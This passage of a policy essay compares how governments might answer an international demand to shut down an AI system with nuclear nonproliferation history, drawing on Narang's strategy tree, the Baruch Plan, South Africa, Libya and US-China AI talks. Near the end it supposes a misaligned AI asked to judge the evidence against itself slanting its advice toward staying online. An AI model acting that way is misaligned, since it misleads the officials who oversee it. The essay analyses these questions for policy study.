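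Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. A Pentagon spokesman had said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions." The label barred the military from using the company's models and barred contractors from using them in their work for the Pentagon. The Trump administration told all other federal agencies to stop using them too.

The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. HSF Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked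 the full court to rehear the case.

The government's argument also applies to some proposals for halting AI. If an American developer's ability to restrain its own model is a security risk, a foreign government's ability to do so would surely be a greater one. These proposals depend on giving rivals that ability, for instance through chips that stop working unless several governments approve. American officials who objected to two restrictions in a contract are unlikely to accept giving China that ability.

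The dispute is imperfect evidence, though. Trump's advisers had been attacking Anthropic since at least October 2025, and they might have tolerated the same restrictions from a company they liked. The dispute also concerned military use, where any government would be least willing to accept limits.

In February the US government demanded freer use of Anthropic's models, and in June it declared the newest ones too dangerous for any foreigner to use. HSF Kramer interprets both as part of a single policy, in which the United States wants unrestricted use of AI for itself and tighter limits on everyone else's access. A government with that policy may well shut down a system when its own officials are worried, as Lutnick did, but it would probably be much less willing to do so when the worry came from abroad.

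### The US–China dialogue

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. This was the first AI dialogue only within those talks, although *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it the two countries' first.

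Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They did not say what would count as an incident or how much each side would have to reveal (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

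Kratsios quickly set limits on the American side, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would not require either government to let the other test its models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plans also included no commitment to slow development.

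Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum safety rules for AI, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

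As Bessent described it, the promise about military decisions is much broader than the 2024 one, but vague. An officer who spends two seconds approving a target picked by a machine could count as involved. Outsiders could not check even that brief approval without seeing inside a military command center.

Neither government has announced that it will accept any inspection of its AI systems or data centers. The incident channel depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents, so it resembles a nuclear declaration that nobody audits. It could still help if an AI system caused damage abroad, because a prompt warning might stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The first real shutdown demand might even come through this channel, although neither side has promised to act on one.

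Some have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963 but did not agree to station inspectors at each other's missile plants until 1987.

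## Which response would serve which state

A government that received a shutdown demand would have to choose a response that suited its strength, its allies and its fears. Vipin Narang offers the most developed theory of how governments make similar choices about nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) pointed out that scholars had mostly asked why states want these weapons and had largely ignored how they try to get them. He described four strategies. A hedger acquires the skills and plants it would need for a bomb but stops short of building one. A sprinter builds openly and as fast as it can. A state in "sheltered pursuit", which is how Narang classed Israel's program, builds while a great power protects it from punishment. A hider builds in secret and hopes to finish before anyone notices.

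These strategies are ways of getting a weapon, while a government facing a shutdown demand would already have the AI system. The strategies still match the possible responses fairly well. Sprinting goes with open refusal, and hiding goes with concealment. Sheltered pursuit goes with refusing to acknowledge the system, which needs a protector willing to tolerate that refusal, as the United States did with Israel. Hedging goes with delay or a reversible halt. Withdrawal matches no single strategy, because a state might leave a treaty under several of them.

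### Narang's decision tree

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* expanded the theory to book length. The theory works as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted strategy. Shaw's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022) goes through the questions in order and explains that there are three kinds of hedging.

| Question | Answer that ends the search | Predicted strategy | Examples |
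|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state face an acute security threat? | No | Technical hedging: develop the technology and keep the option | Argentina, Brazil |
| Has a great power formally promised to defend it? | Yes | Insurance hedging: build only if the promise fails | Japan, West Germany |
| Is there a political consensus at home for a bomb? | No | Hard hedging: wait on the threshold | Sweden, Switzerland |
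| Is the state too strong for others to stop? | Yes | Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, China, India |
| Will a great power protect the program for its own reasons? | Yes | Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| The same question | No | Hiding | Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Africa |

According to MIT, Narang counts 29 states that made some effort toward a bomb, 19 that tried to build one and 10 that succeeded. All six sprinters and all three states in sheltered pursuit succeeded. Of the ten states that tried hiding, only South Africa got its weapons (Switzer 2024, *Seeking The Bomb*).

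The perfect scores for sprinting and sheltered pursuit are less informative than they look, because they partly reflect how the strategies are defined. A state counts as a sprinter if it is too strong for others to stop, so the definition largely implies success. Sheltered pursuit has a similar problem, because a program that lost its protector's support would probably be classified under another strategy. Taiwan and South Korea, both close to the United States, are classified as hiders. The poor record of hiding is more informative, because a state doesn't have to get caught to count as a hider.

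MIT also reports that the tree gives the right answer for more than 85 percent of the historical cases, but Narang developed it from those same cases. Switzer calls it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. He also objects that a signed defense treaty matters less than whether the ally believes its protector will honor it. That objection would also apply to AI, where no treaty yet promises anyone a share of an ally's best system.

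The questions need some rewording to fit a shutdown demand. Would losing the system leave the state dangerously behind an enemy? Would an ally lend it a comparable system? Do its government, army and companies agree on keeping the system? Could outsiders force a halt with sanctions, sabotage or bombs, and would a great power step in if they tried?

### The Baruch Plan

Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran were all weaker than the governments that wanted to inspect them, which probably explains why none of them relied mainly on open refusal. Iran came close after Resolution 1696, and North Korea refuses openly now that it has nuclear weapons. There is little evidence of how a great power would respond, partly because other governments have seldom confronted one. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) lists the Soviet Union, France, China and India as cases in which others considered a coercive confrontation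 and decided against it.

The nearest precedent is the failed American plan of 1946. On June 14 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, license the rest, and send inspectors everywhere. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

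Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would come afterward, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union could not accept a sequence that stopped its program while American bombs still existed, and the United States could not accept giving up its bombs before anyone could check for new ones. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

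The commission approved Baruch's main points at the end of December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the vote had no effect. The first Soviet reactor had started up in Moscow on December 25, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

The Soviet Union rejected the terms, made a counteroffer that its rival was sure to turn down, and kept building its bomb in secret for 32 months. It suffered very little for refusing, because the Security Council could not punish a permanent member and the United States was unwilling to start a war.

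Baruch's plan offered general control rather than demanding that one program stop, so it is only loosely comparable to a shutdown demand. But the dispute over sequence would almost certainly recur. A government told to switch off its best AI system would ask what its rival would switch off, and when. If the demand came with penalties that no veto could block, the United States or China would be giving up a protection that each has had since 1945.

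### A leading power

The United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems, and both can veto a Security Council resolution. Each sees the other as a serious threat, neither has a more powerful state to protect it, and nobody could bomb either one into compliance without risking a nuclear war. If the public and government in either country agreed on keeping the system, Narang's decision tree would lead to sprinting.

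That agreement is the uncertain part, at least in the United States. OpenAI's leaders have asked for limits, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two models offline. According to Shaw, Narang thinks the two main ways to prevent proliferation are to slow a program down and to divide the domestic consensus behind it. Foreign governments could try the second by giving their evidence of danger to American scientists and legislators instead of delivering an ultimatum. An ultimatum from Beijing would probably strengthen that consensus, because American officials who shared the worry would have to explain why they were siding with China.

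Open refusal would serve a leading power better than it would have served the state in any of the four nuclear cases. The government could refuse without sounding defiant by saying that it took the concern seriously, disputing the evidence, and offering to discuss a halt on both sides, much as Gromyko did. The talks would require little of the government, and the system would keep running. A leading power is more likely to comply with a shutdown demand if the state making it offers to stop a comparable system of its own at the same time.

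### A protected ally

For an ally, the result depends mostly on who makes the demand. If it came from the protector's rival, the protector would have good reason to shelter the ally, which could then refuse to acknowledge the system. This would work for a military system that few outsiders knew about, but not for a commercial model with foreign customers, who would know it was running.

If the protector itself made the demand, the ally would probably give in. Pauly's list of nuclear pressure campaigns includes six American attempts on governments that depended on the United States. Four won concessions, one each from West Germany and South Korea and two from Taiwan. The exceptions were Pakistan and Israel, whose Dimona case is famous partly because it was unusual. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr 2019) also says that South Korea and Taiwan gave up pursuing nuclear weapons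 under American pressure.

Allies can also bargain through what Switzer calls "reverse leverage," in which a weaker state gets concessions from a protector that needs it. West Germany used the American wish to control escalation in Europe to get American nuclear weapons on loan. An ally told to shut down its own AI system could ask for guaranteed access to its protector's, which would be a smaller concession than lending nuclear weapons. But the sudden cutoff of Fable 5 has made such a guarantee harder to believe.

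### A weaker state with large data centers

The third kind of state has no veto and no firm protector, but it has large data centers on its territory. Under Narang's decision tree, it would choose hiding if it badly wanted to keep the system. Hiding would be hard because its data centers are conspicuous and it depends on foreign suppliers for chips and spare parts, but it could still hide a copy of the model.

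Such a state may not want to resist at all. Iraq and Iran had spent billions on their own programs, but a country that rents out computing space may have little stake in any one system. A foreign company may own both the model and the chips, in which case the company's home government could order the halt itself, as the June 2026 order showed. The host's easiest reply would be to refer the demand to that government.

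A weaker state that had trained its own model and meant to keep it would do best to delay. It could agree in principle, ask for the evidence, raise points of law, and admit visitors to one data center while the lawyers discussed the others. Delay is also the response least likely to provoke an attack while the talks seem to be making progress. Iran delayed, with interruptions, for more than twenty years before anyone bombed its plants.

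### What each response requires

The responses have different preconditions. Withdrawal requires a signed treaty, and cheating requires inspectors who have a right to visit.

| Response | What it presupposes | What outsiders would see | Time it might gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Enough strength to survive the reaction | An admitted system that keeps running | Unlimited, unless someone forces the issue | Sanctions or sabotage, and rivals with an excuse to race |
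| Refusal to acknowledge | A secret system and no duty to declare it | The same answer to every question | Decades, with a willing protector | No commercial use, and dependence on the protector |
| Delay | Talks, or an agreement with unclear terms | Meetings, partial access, missed deadlines | Weeks to years | Suspicion that grows with each extension |
| Concealment | A promise to halt or to admit inspectors | An apparent halt | Until an insider or a spy reveals it | Disbelief later, even if the state becomes honest |
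| Withdrawal | A treaty with an exit clause | A dated notice | The notice period, then no limit | Loss of legal cover and of some friends |
| Reversible halt | Control over the company or agency that runs the system | The service stops | None while it lasts, but a restart takes hours | Lost income and lost use |

As of December 2026, no AI treaty of this kind is in force, so states have none to withdraw from. Concealment would begin only after a government had promised something. A government that received a demand tomorrow could refuse it, say nothing, stall, or switch the system off and keep the weights.

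The last of these would probably be more tempting than anything in the nuclear record, because a nuclear hedger has to keep expensive plants and specialists to stay within months or years of a bomb, while an AI hedger needs only a file and access to chips.

Secret copies would take very little time to make. Suppose that a large model's weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and that the data center has a connection of 10 billion bits per second:

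8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

The copy would be finished in about 13 minutes. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, inspectors would have to arrive within 24 hours of a request, which would be far too late to prevent the copying.

### How much ground a delay gains

Training a better system takes much longer than copying an existing one, so here the length of the delay matters a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a way to estimate how much. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. The usual figure is for success half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this horizon doubles about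 every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. If that pace holds, then

growth during a delay = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

The table applies this to some waiting periods from earlier disputes and proposals.

| Delay | Where the period comes from | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 days | Deadline for disputed access in the 2015 Iran deal | 1.2 times | 31 hours |
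| 90 days | Notice for leaving the NPT | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 12 months | Notice for leaving the draft superintelligence treaty | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 17 months | Time since inspectors last checked Iran's 60 percent uranium | 26 times | 710 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 710 hours is about 18 weeks of skilled work. The wait of more than three and a half years for access to the building at Parchin would give a factor of over 3,000, but the formula shouldn't be trusted for a delay that long.

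These figures are best read as upper bounds for a program under pressure. The 3.6-month figure describes the best public models from companies that can buy chips freely, hire worldwide and earn money from customers. A government resisting a shutdown demand might lose its chip imports, foreign engineers and cloud contracts within weeks. A secret site would have less computing power, and fewer people could know about the project. Even Iran, whose negotiators boasted of gaining time, left its first cascade idle from 2003 to 2006.

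The growth also applies only if the state uses the delay to train a new model, since delay does not improve a finished one. Rivals move at the same pace or faster, so a state that gained 26-fold in 17 months might not have improved its position relative to any of them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, the growth over 17 months is between 20 and 38 times. The horizon estimates were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

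Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the easier range, so the finding matters more for interpreting the past trend than for forecasting the next year. It is still a reason not to read "26 times" as "26 times as capable."

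*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to such projections, comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so Naam's figures may better indicate what a government would gain in practice. Progress could also be faster than projected, mainly if AI speeds up AI research and shortens the doubling time, but a program cut off from chips is one of the less likely places for that to happen first.

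On any of these readings, a few weeks of delay gains a state very little. The growth in the horizon over 24 days, or even 90, is smaller than the possible error in measuring the horizon. As far as the race is concerned, governments making a demand could accept a fixed deadline of that length. Talks with no end date are much more dangerous to them. If the system is already doing harm, even 24 days may be too long, because it would be running the whole time.

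### When giving in makes sense

The discussion so far assumes that the state wants to resist, but states facing nuclear pressure have conceded more often than the famous cases suggest. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear program by threatening sanctions or force, aimed at 14 states. The target made some nuclear concession in 15 of them, or 71 percent. Across demands of all kinds, "stronger" states get their way only about 36 percent of the time.

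Pauly's explanation relies on the assurance dilemma, the same problem that left Saddam Hussein with no hope of ending sanctions. Anything that makes a threat more believable, such as more troops, more allies or harsher laws, also makes it harder for the target to believe that giving in will end the punishment.

Targets have several reasons to doubt that complying will spare them punishment. The demand may be a pretext for an attack. The same sanctions may be tied to other complaints, so settling one brings no relief. Another government, or a legislature, may go on punishing the target after the government negotiating with it is satisfied. A confession may also reveal something that prompts new demands. Pauly recommends separating the demands so that each has its own penalty, restraining those who might undermine a deal, and showing the target what the other side already knows.

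South Africa shows how this can go wrong. In the 1970s it secretly enriched uranium and dug two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert for a nuclear test. Soviet satellites photographed the site in July 1977, and the Soviet government told the United States. When the South Africans denied everything, American diplomats showed them photographs. President Jimmy Carter did not insist on a confession. "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so," he wrote on a memo. South Africa promised not to test, and the crisis ended within weeks.

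South Africa went on building the bomb anyway. Its leaders faced pressure to join the NPT and to end apartheid, the system of white minority rule, and they came to believe that joining the NPT would not spare them punishment over apartheid. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In September 1985, with sanctions hurting the economy, a cabinet committee reviewed the program and kept it. The next year, the U.S. Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto and passed a sanctions law that included both the nuclear and apartheid demands. South Africa built six bombs in all.

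South Africa also had an ordinary military motive, since Cuban troops with Soviet weapons were fighting in neighboring Angola, and that alone might have made it hold out. The assurance dilemma explains well why sanctions did not change its mind, but not why it disarmed. Pauly himself attributes disarmament mainly to the end of apartheid, because the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority one. The Cuban troops were also leaving Angola by then.

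South Africa ended its nuclear weapons program in 1989, joined the NPT in July 1991 and had dismantled the weapons by that September, but it did not disclose the program until 1993. Kerr describes the inspections as a success because South Africa cooperated and gave inspectors a standing invitation to any site connected to the program. Pauly, however, uses archives to show that officials planned from 1989 to conceal the past weapons work from the IAEA. Both accounts can be right about different years. A government may find it easier to admit inspectors after it has decided what to say about the past.

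Libya is the better test of assurance. It belonged to the NPT and had bought centrifuge parts and weapon designs from the Khan network, but it was far from having a bomb. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it was giving up its weapons program. By Kerr's account, it let inspectors do more than its agreements required, and by September 2008 the IAEA considered its investigation of Libya's undeclared work closed.

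The threat of force surely helped bring Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, to a deal, but it was not enough alone, though many people credited the invasion of Iraq that spring with frightening him into one. Pauly finds that each increase in the threat, including the capture of Saddam Hussein, made Qaddafi ask for more assurance. The British and Americans showed the Libyans how much they already knew about Libya's purchases, so that a confession would add little. They also excluded officials who might wreck the talks. Fewer documents have survived for Libya than for South Africa or Iraq, so this account relies more on what British and American participants remember.

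In 2011 American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, who was killed. The cause was a civil war, not a nuclear dispute, but that would do little to reassure a ruler deciding whether to disarm. Pauly counts Libya among the states that were given assurances others later broke. Iran still made its own deal four years later, and the United States left it in 2018.

An AI shutdown demand could run into the same difficulty. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for reasons unrelated to any one system. If the restrictions would stay whether or not China halted the system, threatening to keep them would give China no reason to halt it. A credible offer would need a penalty or reward tied only to that system. The demanding government would also have to show its evidence, which might reveal how it had been spying.

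AI makes it easier to give a government believable assurances in return for a halt. Pauly expects assurances to be more believable between equals, because each can retaliate if the other breaks its word. A government that had halted a model but kept the weights could restart it the same day if the promised reward never came. Qaddafi had no such option once his centrifuges were on their way to the United States. But while keeping the weights would make a government willing to halt, it would also make the halt worth less to everyone else. Full proof of the halt would be harder still to get, since Coe and Vaynman's work on Iraq suggests that access good enough to catch cheating can also help an attacker.

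### A danger to its own government

A nuclear weapon serves the country that owns it and threatens others, but a misaligned AI system may be most dangerous to the government that runs it. A demand to shut the system down could therefore be a useful warning. A government that believed the warning would want to stop the system for its own sake, so nobody would need to threaten it.

A government would have difficulty believing a warning that its own AI is misaligned. Israel's leaders knew what was under Dimona, and Saddam knew that he had no weapons, even if he could not be sure what every scientist had hidden at home. But a government may not know whether its AI is misaligned, because its engineers may disagree and tests can miss the problem. The warning would also come from a rival that stood to gain from a halt. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 showed that even a government and a company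 in the same country can disagree about the danger.

The government would then need advice, and some of it might come from the accused system. Officials already use AI to summarize intelligence and draft policy. If they asked a misaligned system to assess the evidence against it, the answer might favor keeping it running, and they could have trouble spotting the slant in an otherwise competent memo. An aligned system might give the same answer. Officials could consult a different model, but it might share the fault if its developers had trained it in a similar way or on the first one's output. They would be safer relying on people who had worked without the system from the start, if they could still find enough of them.

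The danger an AI system poses to its own owner makes sincere compliance more likely than it was in the nuclear cases, but doubts about the evidence also make honest refusal more likely. A government could keep running a dangerous system while sincerely believing it was safe. Nuclear inspectors almost never faced this problem, because the people refusing them usually knew what an inspection would find.

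### Few cases, and mostly troubled ones

Nineteen attempts to build a bomb and 21 attempts to stop one are a small sample, and they overlap. The cases are also not independent, because the states watched each other. North Korea cited Iraq, and Qaddafi worried about becoming the next Saddam. No decision should rest solely on percentages drawn from so few cases.

Pauly's 71 percent also depends heavily on what counts as a concession, and he includes temporary ones. By the dates he gives, 5 of the 15 ended or were limited to a single episode, including the North Korean freeze and both Iranian deals. Three of the 10 lasting concessions came from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet weapons. Kerr thinks their situation has little bearing on other countries. A fourth was South Africa's disarmament, which pressure does not explain. Without these four cases, 6 of 17 attempts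 won lasting concessions, or 35 percent. This sorting is rough, but it suggests that nuclear pressure has worked about as often as pressure usually does.

Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran are also not a representative sample. They are well documented because they resisted, so a history of only these four makes resistance look normal. Shaw raises a broader version of this objection to Narang's work, which covers only states that explored getting the bomb and so cannot explain the majority that never tried. Most governments joined the NPT and kept to it. Many would probably comply with a shutdown demand too, particularly if the AI system mattered little to them. The four cases are a better guide to the minority that would resist.

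The list of known cases can also leave out successes. South Africa is on the list of states that built the bomb in secret because it announced this itself, after dismantling the weapons. American intelligence had suspected the weapons existed but could not prove it, and apparently never learned of the building that held them. Hiding may therefore succeed more often than one time in ten. This matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, because a state could keep a secret copy of a model without having to bury waste or conduct a test.
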